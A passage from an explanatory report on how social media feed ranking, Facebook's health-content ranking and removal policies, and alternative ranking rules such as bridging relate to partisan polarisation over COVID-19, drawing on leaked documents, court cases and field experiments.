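| KFF, May 2026 | Belief in false claims | No | Yes, but not how feeds affected it |
| Hart and colleagues | Mentions of politicians and scientists | No | No |
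| *Politicizing the Pandemic?* | Party conflict | No | No |
| *A Role for News Media in Mass Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic* | Party cues and sharing on Twitter | No | No, it compared counties |
| *Depolarized by the Media?* | One-sided news use | No | Yes |
| Kolb and colleagues | Similarity of topics | Only with their own model | No |

None of these studies changed a feed's ranking and then measured how far apart the parties were on COVID-19, so they provide no direct evidence of ranking's effect on that gap. The closest is an experiment by Guess and colleagues, which gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from September to December 2020. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on issue polarisation. But the parties had already held opposing positions on COVID-19 for months by September, so the experiment couldn't show whether ranking had helped to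 create them.

Indirect evidence gives some reason to think that ranking made the divide worse. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking increased the share of political tweets that were hostile to the other side. If the ranking treated tweets about masks and vaccines the same way in 2020, users would have seen more tweets presenting the pandemic as party conflict than in a chronological feed. Altay and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets did much better on Facebook than in website visits, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns unreliable sources rather than partisan hostility.

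Ranking could also have contributed through the supply effect, if politicians attacked mask rules more often because attacks spread further than appeals for caution. None of the evidence reviewed here shows that online reactions led any party leader to take a position on masks or vaccines. Such evidence would be hard to find because leaders were also responding to voters, donors, business owners and each other.

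The partisan gap in approval of the pandemic response narrowed in American states where governors broke with their national party. The large platforms' ranking formulas can't explain this difference, because they don't vary by state. Governors' choices are a possible explanation, though this doesn't rule out an effect that ranking had in every state at once.

Other countries provide a similar but weaker check. People in Britain, France and Germany used the same Facebook as Americans. Yet in Altay and colleagues' data, untrustworthy outlets received a larger share of engagement in the United States than across the four countries together, probably because publishers and audiences differed. These figures are about sources and don't show how far apart each country's parties were. A better test would be to ask party supporters the same questions about masks and vaccines in countries where leaders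 agreed about the virus and in countries where they didn't. If ranking alone could make a disease a partisan issue, supporters should have divided in both groups of countries.

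## What changed when platforms treated health content differently

During the pandemic, Facebook changed how it ranked health posts and removed many posts about vaccines. This is the best-documented case of a platform treating health differently from other subjects. The evidence covers what people saw and how they reacted on the site, but not whether Democrats and Republicans moved closer together or further apart.

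### Predicting what happens further down the chain

After its 2018 change, Facebook's ranking formula included a prediction that staff called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions). Unlike most predictions in the formula, it concerned people other than the one looking at the post. Hagey and Horwitz explain that a post ranked higher if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares.

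A hypothetical example shows why this favoured provocative posts. Suppose 1% of viewers reshare a clinic's vaccination hours and 2% reshare a politician's attack on a vaccine rule. Each reshare leads to two more comments or shares for the clinic's post and 15 for the attack. For every 100 people who see each post, the clinic's gets two of these later comments or shares and the politician's gets 30. The attack therefore receives 15 times as much credit, although viewers are only twice as likely to reshare it. A reader with no interest in the attack may see it because strangers are likely to argue about it later.

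Facebook's staff had already linked "angry" reactions to health misinformation and anti-vaccine material. A November 2019 memo quoted by CBS News reported that such posts were also shared much more often, which suggests that these were the health posts that benefited.

In spring 2020, Facebook stopped using the downstream prediction for posts that its software classified as civic or health-related. Hagey and Horwitz report that early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content, and an internal Facebook memo, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, mentions "proven effects on misinformation", but neither source gives a figure. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, an index of leaked documents compiled by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists a launch note called "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". The note's title suggests that Facebook replaced the prediction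 with another measure, which would make it harder to tell what caused any improvement.

The change also depended on software recognising which posts were about politics or health. The *Big Levers* memo warned that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. It therefore proposed a month-long test there of dropping the prediction for all posts. It also proposed testing whether to slow posts that were spreading quickly and demote posts that had been reshared at least twice. It argued that such rules were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts, because the rules changed how everything spread.

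### Where the 12% and 7% figures come from

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Stray, Iyer and their co-authors cite a 12% fall in misinformation and a 7% fall in negative interactions after Facebook moved away from engagement-based ranking for health content. These figures come from a test run after the spring 2020 change, not from the change itself. The Associated Press found the test in the documents Haugen leaked and described it in WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*.

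Facebook's researchers ranked vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of popularity for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. These users saw nearly 12% less content making claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more content from health authorities such as the World Health Organization. Their negative interactions on the site fell by 7%.

The test both stopped ranking content by engagement and started ranking it by trustworthiness. The second change may explain most of the effect, because the chronological feed tested in 2020 also ignored predicted engagement but showed people more material from untrustworthy sources.

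The published account doesn't report how long the test lasted, how uncertain the estimates were or how common debunked claims were to begin with. If one vaccine post in 100 contained such a claim, a 12% fall would reduce that to 0.88 in 100.

The test also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind or got vaccinated. Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories did 46 times as much damage as flagged ones. If so, a 12% cut in flagged stories alone would remove only about 0.3% of the total damage. Ranking by trustworthiness might have achieved more by demoting misleading stories from unreliable websites. But the most viewed story in Allen and colleagues' data came from a mainstream outlet, so such a ranking might have promoted it.

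Reordering posts also left the comments beneath them in place. Facebook found in February 2021 that as many as 60% of comments on vaccine posts were anti-vaccine or vaccine-reluctant. UNICEF and the World Health Organization turned down free advertising on Facebook because of such comments. An employee proposed switching off comments on vaccine posts until the company could detect the problem comments, but Facebook did not adopt the proposal.

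Staff reported the results of the ranking test in March 2021, when about 10% of Americans had received a first dose, and some wanted to adopt the new ranking immediately. Facebook shelved some of the suggestions and introduced others in April, saying it needed time to consider and implement the changes. Critics said the company feared losing engagement. That is plausible given Zuckerberg's earlier reluctance to accept such losses, but the Associated Press doesn't report how the new ranking affected engagement.

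### The same approach to political posts

In August 2021, Facebook extended the idea to politics. Meta announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) that some tests would give less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

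Stray, Iyer and their co-authors summarise what happened when Facebook removed predicted comments and shares from its formula for ranking political content. Visits to the platform fell by 0.18%. "Angry" reactions fell by more than half, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also decreased.

This is some of the best evidence that a platform can reduce hostile reactions with little downside for itself. It is weaker evidence about hostility between the parties. "Angry" reactions could fall because people saw fewer political posts, because the posts they saw were milder, or both. Facebook's figures don't show whether users felt any warmer towards their opponents.

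Meta then tried to reduce political content more broadly. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Election Law Blog, the company considered ending all recommendations of political content but backed off. Social Media Today reports that demoting politics more heavily reduced views for high-quality news publishers more than for less trusted ones, and led users to complain more about misinformation. Overall engagement didn't rise either, although Meta had said that people wanted less politics.

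Ranking posts without using predicted comments and shares removes an advantage that provocative political posts had over calmer ones. Demoting all posts on a subject, however, penalises careful reports along with insults. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) links Facebook's changes to a decline in news visibility, and raises the concern that people who see less news will know less and be easier to mislead. The same could happen with health if a platform demoted every post about vaccines because some started fights.

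### Removing posts instead of ranking them

Facebook also deleted vaccine content. On 18 November 2020 it removed one of its largest anti-vaccine pages, Stop Mandatory Vaccination. On 3 December it said it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the rule to vaccines in general.

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of these removals in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*. They identified 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The pages were split almost evenly, with 114 anti-vaccine and 102 pro-vaccine, but 92 of the groups were anti-vaccine and only eight were pro-vaccine.

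The researchers used a comparative interrupted time series. They took a year of data up to 15 November 2020, projected its trends forward to February 2022, and compared the projections with what happened. They then compared the anti-vaccine result with the pro-vaccine one, to allow for events that affected both:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{anti-vaccine actual} \div \text{anti-vaccine projected}}{\text{pro-vaccine actual} \div \text{pro-vaccine projected}}$$

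Posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to 49% of the projected number, and posts on pro-vaccine pages fell to 72%. The ratio of the two is 0.68, so anti-vaccine pages had about a third fewer posts than if they had followed the pro-vaccine trend.

| Compared with projection | Anti-vaccine | Pro-vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on pages | −51% | −28% |
| Posts in groups | −68% | +15% (−8% to +45%) |
| Engagement on pages | −27% (−72% to +90%) | −22% (−31% to −12%) |
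| Engagement in groups | +33% (+5% to +69%) | +9% (−3% to +23%) |

Facebook removed 37 of the anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the anti-vaccine groups, along with 12 pro-vaccine pages and three pro-vaccine groups. People posted much less in the anti-vaccine groups, but total engagement there was a third higher than projected. These figures imply that each remaining post drew about four times the projected engagement.

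Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that the removals did not produce a lasting fall in engagement. Their data support this better for groups than for pages. On pages, the plausible range for the change in engagement includes both a fall of almost three-quarters and a near doubling, so the removals could have reduced engagement substantially without the researchers detecting it. In groups, the increase in engagement was not clearly different from the change in the eight pro-vaccine groups.

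Another problem is that COVID-19 vaccines became available just as the new rules began, so interest in vaccines would probably have risen above the earlier trend anyway. Engagement might have risen even more if Facebook had removed nothing. The pro-vaccine comparison corrects for this only if the rollout increased interest equally on both sides.

The remaining content also changed. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41% higher than projected, and the odds that it discussed school vaccine mandates doubled. Links to politically one-sided websites became more common on anti-vaccine pages and in anti-vaccine groups. On a nine-point scale of political slant, links on anti-vaccine pages moved 0.28 points to the right, and those on pro-vaccine pages moved 0.09 points to the left.

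This is rare evidence of health material becoming more partisan after a platform intervened, but the shift was small and had other possible causes. Joe Biden became president two months into the period, and vaccine mandates followed. Both gave opponents of vaccination a reason to link to partisan websites, regardless of what Facebook removed.

### Why removals may not last

Broniatowski and colleagues explain their results by Facebook's architecture, which gives users several routes to the same material:

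- **Pages link to each other.** Links between anti-vaccine pages became much less common, but the surviving pages still formed a connected network. Someone who lost one page could find another.
- **Groups and pages repeat each other's posts.** Some shared the same link within 33 seconds of one another, so deleting one copy left others. Facebook broke up part of this network, but new groups reconnected it.
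- **The feed promotes posts that draw reactions.** Followers could still help a surviving post reach more people by reacting to it.

Users could also leave for platforms with looser rules, and links to three of these, Rumble, BitChute and Gab, became about three times as common as before. The researchers' simulation matched the later data best when they assumed that removals sent the audience to the remaining pages and groups without reducing its interest.

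Broniatowski and colleagues' evidence about the feed is the least convincing part of their study. After Facebook stopped counting "angry" reactions when ranking posts in September 2020, the odds of such a reaction on anti-vaccine pages fell to about half the projected level, while the odds of other reactions rose by 43%. They suggest that anti-vaccine users got around the change by using other reactions. But "angry" reactions should become less common once they no longer boost a post's ranking, even if nobody is trying to evade the change.

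Demotion may work differently. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* examined Facebook's policy of reducing the reach of repeat offenders. After a website or group had shared two or more links that fact-checkers rated false, its engagement per post fell significantly. However, this result covers the penalised sources, while Broniatowski and colleagues tried to measure a whole community. Engagement with one website could fall while its audience moves to another.

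### What Meta told its users

In June 2021, the D.C. Attorney General began investigating whether Meta had misled consumers about its efforts against vaccine misinformation. Meta answered part of the attorney general's subpoena but refused to identify accounts that might have broken its rules or say what it had done about them. In September 2023, D.C.'s highest court ordered it to comply. A 2024 settlement allowed the attorney general to publish about twenty of Meta's internal studies, with redactions.

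The attorney general found that Meta had not explained what its rules covered. Meta promised to remove false claims that could cause imminent harm and to label and demote other false claims. But in a February 2021 study, its users said that misinformation also included facts presented without important context. Meta's staff had a separate system for sorting such material by how strongly it might discourage vaccination. The company said publicly that it would reduce the reach of some sensational or misleading vaccine posts, but did not explain which posts qualified.

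Meta also failed to tell users where they were most likely to see vaccine misinformation. In one segment of Facebook's American users, 111 accounts produced half of the vaccine-hesitant content that people saw. These were 0.016% of the accounts that had posted such content. In May 2021, three months after Meta announced tougher rules for Facebook groups, group administrators told its researchers that they struggled to control false claims. The attorney general's third finding was that Meta didn't warn users about harms its own studies had identified, including greater rejection of the vaccines and less trust in health organisations.

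Meta had defended its record while the investigation was under way. It said that by August 2021 it had removed more than 20 million pieces of COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation, along with over three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to twelve prominent anti-vaccine campaigners. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had traced up to 73% of a sample of anti-vaccine posts to those twelve people, a figure the company called faulty. When the Associated Press asked about the leaked documents, a spokeswoman said they didn't reflect the considerable progress the company had made since.

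Neither side's figures show whether the policy worked. The count of removals leaves out how much people saw before Facebook acted. A list of prolific accounts doesn't show that removing them would reduce the total, and Broniatowski and colleagues' results suggest that other accounts might replace them. The attorney general investigated only whether Meta had been open with users, and took no position on which posts its rules should cover.

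### The case that moderation politicised health

Opponents of these policies argue that Meta and the government did too much. They say demoting and removing contested health claims under pressure from a Democratic White House turned a medical question into a partisan one and gave people good reason to distrust official advice.

The main evidence is in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the committee's Republican-led staff based on tens of thousands of company documents. In April 2021, Nick Clegg told colleagues that Andy Slavitt, a White House adviser, was outraged that Facebook had left up a post comparing COVID-19 vaccines to asbestos. That July, Facebook staff wrote that the Surgeon General wanted them to remove true information about side effects. In August, according to an internal email, Facebook was considering tougher rules because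 of continued criticism from the administration. In September, YouTube sent the White House a draft of its new vaccine policy and asked for feedback.

From February to May 2021, Facebook also removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made, including the theory that it leaked from a laboratory. When Clegg later asked why, an employee blamed pressure from the administration "and others" and said that Facebook shouldn't have done it. The FBI has since judged that the virus probably originated in a laboratory incident.

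Removing posts can damage trust even if most of them are false. As an invented example, suppose that people would see reports of a vaccine side effect in their feeds 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were only a rumour. Seeing no reports should then reassure them, because that is seven times as likely if the side effect isn't real (70% against 10%). Now suppose that platforms remove most such reports, so that people see them 10% of the time if the side effect is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. Seeing no reports is then almost equally likely in both cases (95% against 90%), so a sceptic learns almost nothing from it.

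A party cue can also make moderation look partisan. When President Biden publicly accused Facebook of "killing people" in July 2021, Republicans could reasonably conclude that removing vaccine-sceptical posts was a Democratic cause. Facebook's rules also relied on bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to identify debunked claims, so what counted as false on the platform depended partly on an agency whose leaders change with the government.

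The documents are strong evidence that White House pressure influenced some decisions in 2021, but they don't show that it created the policies. Facebook announced in March 2020, while Trump was president, that it would remove harmful false claims about COVID-19. It extended the policy to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines seven weeks before Biden took office. Pressure also came from the other direction. According to leaked papers described by Gizmodo Australia, fear of political blowback was a major factor in how strictly Facebook enforced its rules, and one team recommended demoting widely debunked COVID-19 hoaxes instead of removing them.

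### *Murthy v. Missouri* and what followed

Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the federal government over this pressure. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that they had no standing to sue, because they hadn't shown that the officials' actions had caused particular restrictions on their posts and were likely to do so again. The court therefore didn't decide whether the government had violated the First Amendment. The majority also noted that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials. The three dissenting judges thought that at least one of the users had shown enough to sue, and that the officials' conduct amounted to coercion.

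Two months later, Zuckerberg wrote to the committee that the administration had repeatedly pressed his company to remove COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not speaking out, but said the final decisions had been Facebook's own.

In January 2025, Meta said it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. Daring Fireball (2025) quoted Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, as saying that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and pointed out that he gave no examples. His estimate covered all removals, so it doesn't show how often Meta wrongly removed health content. Researchers who had studied Meta's data from the 2020 election wrote in Tech Policy Press that they were very sceptical of the changes and worried that nobody outside the company would know their effects. The Bulwark's *Zuckerberg vs.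 Democracy* presented the changes as an attempt to appease Donald Trump, which, if right, would mean that Meta had again changed its rules to suit the party in power.

### Was there a backlash?

The timing counts against moderation as the original cause of the partisan divide. Democrats and Republicans had already moved apart on masks and how dangerous the virus was by autumn 2020, before Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and before Biden took office. Most of the internal emails became public only in 2023 and 2024, so they can't have changed many minds during the vaccine rollout.

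Moderation could still have widened the divide later. Biden's accusation and Facebook's removals were public at the time, and the gap in mask-wearing grew between early 2021 and that summer. Links on anti-vaccine pages also shifted politically to the right over the same period. But vaccines, mandates and a new president arrived in those months too, and any of them could have had the same effect.

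KFF's January 2026 poll showed that the partisan divide over COVID-19 vaccines persisted after platforms relaxed their rules. This is weak evidence against the idea that the rules had caused a backlash, since lost trust may take years to recover and party leaders were still giving opposite messages about the vaccines.

None of this evidence measures the same people's trust before and after they learned that a platform had removed a health post. Researchers could test the effect of learning this by randomly telling some people about a removal, varying whether the company or the government had asked for it, and measuring trust in doctors and health agencies among supporters of each party.

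The argument is strongest against deleting true or disputed statements at an official's request. It is much weaker against Facebook's decision to stop using predicted reshares to rank health posts. That change didn't require the company to judge whether any claim was true, though it did have to decide which posts counted as health content.

### The rules now

Most large platforms have dropped the special rules they adopted for COVID-19. Twitter (now X) stopped enforcing its rule against misleading COVID-19 information in November 2022. YouTube ended the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024, and in September 2025 its parent company told the House committee that creators banned under those rules could apply to return. TikTok kept a broader ban on harmful health misinformation, including misleading claims about vaccines, when it revised its guidelines in 2025.

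Meta now moderates misinformation differently in the United States than elsewhere. In other countries, under *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, its guideline as of March 2026, it demotes and labels posts that fact-checkers rate false, altered or partly false. It generally labels posts that lack context without demoting them, although such posts resemble the misleading vaccine stories that Allen and colleagues found most damaging. In the United States, Meta has replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and which don't reduce a post's reach.

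Researchers could use this difference to learn what demotion achieves, by comparing how false health claims spread in the United States and elsewhere before and after the change. They would need Meta's cooperation to do it well, because in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool that supplied Broniatowski and colleagues' data.

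## Alternative ranking rules and how they performed

When Facebook stopped using predicted reshares to rank health posts, it set one weight in its scoring formula to zero. Most proposals for better feeds also change that formula, which multiplies the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. A platform can change the weights or add new terms:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a P(a \mid u,i)\, w_a + \alpha V(u,i) - \beta H(i) + \gamma R(i) + \delta B(i)$$

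*V* is how much the user would say they value the item, *H* is how hostile it is, *R* is how reliable its source is, and *B*, for bridging, is how strongly people who usually disagree with each other all approve of it. The Greek letters are weights that the platform chooses. If it sets all four to zero, the feed goes back to engagement-based ranking.

The simplest change is to stop counting some reactions. In the invented example of the clinic and the politician, the politician's attack ranked first because replies and reshares counted ten times as much as likes. If only likes counted, the clinic's post would rank first, with a score of 0.12 to the attack's 0.04. But this change only removes the boost from the dropped reactions, so a calmly worded false claim that many people like keeps its full score.

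Adding stated preferences means asking some users which posts they want to see and training a model to predict everyone else's answers. None of the field experiments described so far tested how such a feed affects attitudes. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter suggests this kind of feed might not help much, because the tweets people said they wanted included about as many attacks on their opponents as the ranked feed did.

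Platforms can also collect different reactions. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Jonathan Stray described a study that replaced the "like" button with a "respect" button. More people clicked "respect" than "like" on arguments they disagreed with but thought were sound. A recommender could use those clicks to find good arguments from the other side, which is rarely possible with likes.

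### Five rankers on three platforms

The broadest test of alternative rules is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking. A browser extension applied the new rankings to participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds.

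- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if software detected reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity in them.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved items down for qualities such as fearmongering, moral outrage and insults.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradict common ideas about each party, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans.
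- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that outside raters considered reliable, up to 15% of what a person saw in a day. It gave half the weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

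The ranker that demoted toxic items scored them by

$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

where *B* is the average rating for the six good qualities, *P* the average for manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and *T* the average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a politician's well-argued attack on a vaccine rule has ratings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and a nurse's story about a hospital ward has 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Judged by good qualities alone, the attack comes first. With the penalties, it falls to 0.20 and the nurse's story leads with 0.45. Nothing in the formula depends on whether either post is true.

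### What happened to polarisation

Averaged across the five rankers, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group (plausible range 0.003 to 0.051). The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, but the plausible range runs from no change to 3 degrees, so this better-known figure is weaker evidence than the index. People seemed to warm slightly to their opponents and cool slightly towards their own side, though neither change was clear on its own.

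| Ranker | Polarisation index | User experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |

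The first two columns are in standard deviations, and † marks effects statistically significant at the 5% level. Only two rankers had a significant effect on polarisation, but the experiment can't establish that they worked better than the rest. In particular, the two Uprank Bridging rankers were not statistically distinguishable.

Chance may explain some of this. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten main outcomes. If no ranker had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. All five rankers seemed to reduce polarisation, but this is only partly reassuring because they were all compared with the same control group. If that group happened to become unusually hostile, every ranker would appear to reduce polarisation. Better support comes from a separate experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which demoting hostile posts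 on X had a similar effect.

An earlier experiment also supports the Add News result. When researchers asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, the thermometer gap narrowed by about one degree. People with Add News did no better on a quiz about recent headlines, so the ranker probably did not reduce hostility by making them better informed. The added news may have left less room in the feed for angry posts, or reminded people that politics includes more than the parties' attacks on each other.

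### Time, enjoyment and other outcomes

In the main results, people with the new rankers spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11%), but 0.32 more on X (about 11%). The changes are small in minutes because participants spent only eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites on the computers the extension tracked. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed needn't always conflict with a platform's business.

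That conclusion depends on which ranker is used. The pooled figures for time are almost identical to the supplement's figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, possibly because those two started a month before the others. A simple average of all five rankers would give an increase in time on X of only about 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging-based ranking, cut time on X by about a sixth.

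People also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been negatively affected by something, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may dislike negative news, opinions that contradict their own, and posts from accounts they don't follow. Dislike of unfollowed accounts can't be the whole explanation, since Diverse Approval also inserted posts from them and had no clear effect on experience.

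The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy towards the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much opponents supported it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Choosing Add News would therefore slightly reduce hostility but cause some user dissatisfaction. The ranker that demoted toxic items had a similar effect on hostility without a clear loss of satisfaction, so it is the more attractive of the two.

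### Who stayed, and what the extension missed

The researchers screened more than 250,000 people. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. People dropped out of the treated and control groups at similar rates, so dropout probably did not create the effect. But people who keep such an extension for months may respond differently from those who don't. The sample was also 62% Democratic.

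The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants still saw the platforms' usual ranking on other devices, which probably made the effects smaller. The experiment ran for six months, but the three rankers that added posts began only in October. On Facebook they began on October 21, about 12 weeks before the final survey.

Averaging across five ranking rules improved the chance of detecting an effect, but a platform would have to choose one rule, and the evidence for any single rule is much less certain.

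The results also may not apply to platforms that work differently. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, and compared a chronological feed with one ranked by popularity. Ranking made no difference on the Reddit-like network, where separate communities limited what each user could see. On the TikTok-like network, where any post could reach anyone, ranking lowered the average quality of what users saw from 0.38 to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, because a few early posts got nearly all the attention regardless of their quality.

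On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like networks, popularity ranking slightly improved quality. That may only be because the simulation assumed that users reshared only posts that met their personal standard of quality. Its popularity ranking also didn't adapt to each user's tastes, unlike TikTok's. But the simulation is a good reason to test any new rule on each type of platform before adopting it widely.

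### How to measure approval from both sides

A designer of bridging-based ranking has to decide how to combine the two sides' approval. Polis, an online consultation tool, multiplies the approval rates of different groups. Diverse Approval took the lower of the two parties' predicted scores. Burton and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, used the balance between the two sides' upvotes. With invented approval rates, the methods give different results:

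| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Smaller share ÷ larger | Lower share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that pleases one side | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% | 0.09 |
| A dull post that few people like | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 10% | 0.01 |
| A post that both sides like | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 60% | 0.42 |

Only the measure of balance puts the dull post first, because it ignores how few people liked it.

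Designers also disagree about what bridging is for. Stray told Hendrix that he wanted better arguments, in which people understand where they disagree and respect each other. He warned that simply showing people more from the other side can make matters worse, and suggested showing them its clearest and most civil arguments. Other researchers use bridging to bring people's opinions closer together, and a rule that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the other.

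The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no clear effect of Diverse Approval on hostility, but this was a weak test of bridging. The ranker relied on a language model's guesses about what partisans would like, and the team did not systematically check those guesses against real people's opinions. The estimate was also imprecise, with plausible effects ranging from a fall in polarisation of about 0.046 standard deviations, slightly more than the best ranker achieved, to a rise of 0.024.

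### Rules that change what people believe

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) tested agreement and accuracy as ranking criteria instead. First, about 500 Americans voted posts up or down on six topics. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions that could soon be checked, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

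A further 995 people then gave their own views on each topic, read three posts about it and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five rules for choosing the posts:

- Random choice.
- Engagement, the posts with the most votes of either kind.
- Personalised engagement, the posts with the most upvotes from people with the reader's own politics.
- Bridging, the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
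- "Intelligence-based" ranking, the posts that the other side liked and the reader's own side tended to pass over. The aim was to show people inconvenient facts that their own side neglects.

To compare the rules, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition. The table gives the chance that a group with the bridging or intelligence-based feed did better than a group with another feed. A figure of 50% means no difference.

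| Compared with | Bridging: more agreement | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | | |

Bridging produced more agreement than personalised engagement but less than random choice. One possible reason is that its measure of balance could promote posts that few people on either side liked.

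Personalised engagement ranking did worst on both agreement and accuracy, yet people rated its posts as the most insightful. This is a serious problem for ranking by stated preferences, because people may sincerely say that a feed informs them well while it makes their beliefs less accurate. Ranking health posts by how informative users say they are could therefore promote posts that mislead them.

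Engagement-based ranking without personalisation beat the intelligence-based rule on accuracy, even though people found its posts less civil and more emotional than those in any other feed. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* says that the intelligence-based rule beat "engagement-based ranking", but the 2024 figures support this only for the personalised version. In this experiment, showing each side what it already liked did more damage than rewarding strong reactions.

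A later paper on the same experiment, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), reports the same main conclusions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) adds that the effects varied greatly by topic and that neither alternative was best in every case.

Burton and colleagues describe their effects as large, but they compared groups of 100, in which individual differences largely average out, so the effect on one person could be much smaller. They ran no standard significance tests on these comparisons, because drawing more groups would have made any difference look significant. People read only three posts per topic and answered immediately, and none of the topics was medical.

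### How Community Notes decides what to show

X's Community Notes uses bridging to select corrections rather than to rank the feed. Volunteers write notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it scores high enough.

As *Community Notes by X* explains, the system converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and models each one as the sum of four terms:

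$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *u* is the rater and *n* the note. The baseline μ is the same for all ratings. The rater's intercept, *i<sub>u</sub>*, is high for someone who finds most notes helpful, so a generous rater's approval counts for less. The viewpoint scores, *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>*, are the positions of the rater and the note on a spectrum that the software finds in the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is the approval left over after the other terms, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

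Suppose the baseline is 0.3, every rater has an intercept of zero, and X shows notes with an intercept of at least 0.4. Of 100 raters, 90 are on the left with a viewpoint score of −1, and 10 are on the right with a score of +1.

| Note | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Average of all 100 | Note's viewpoint score | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a Republican | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
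| Corrects a statistic | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

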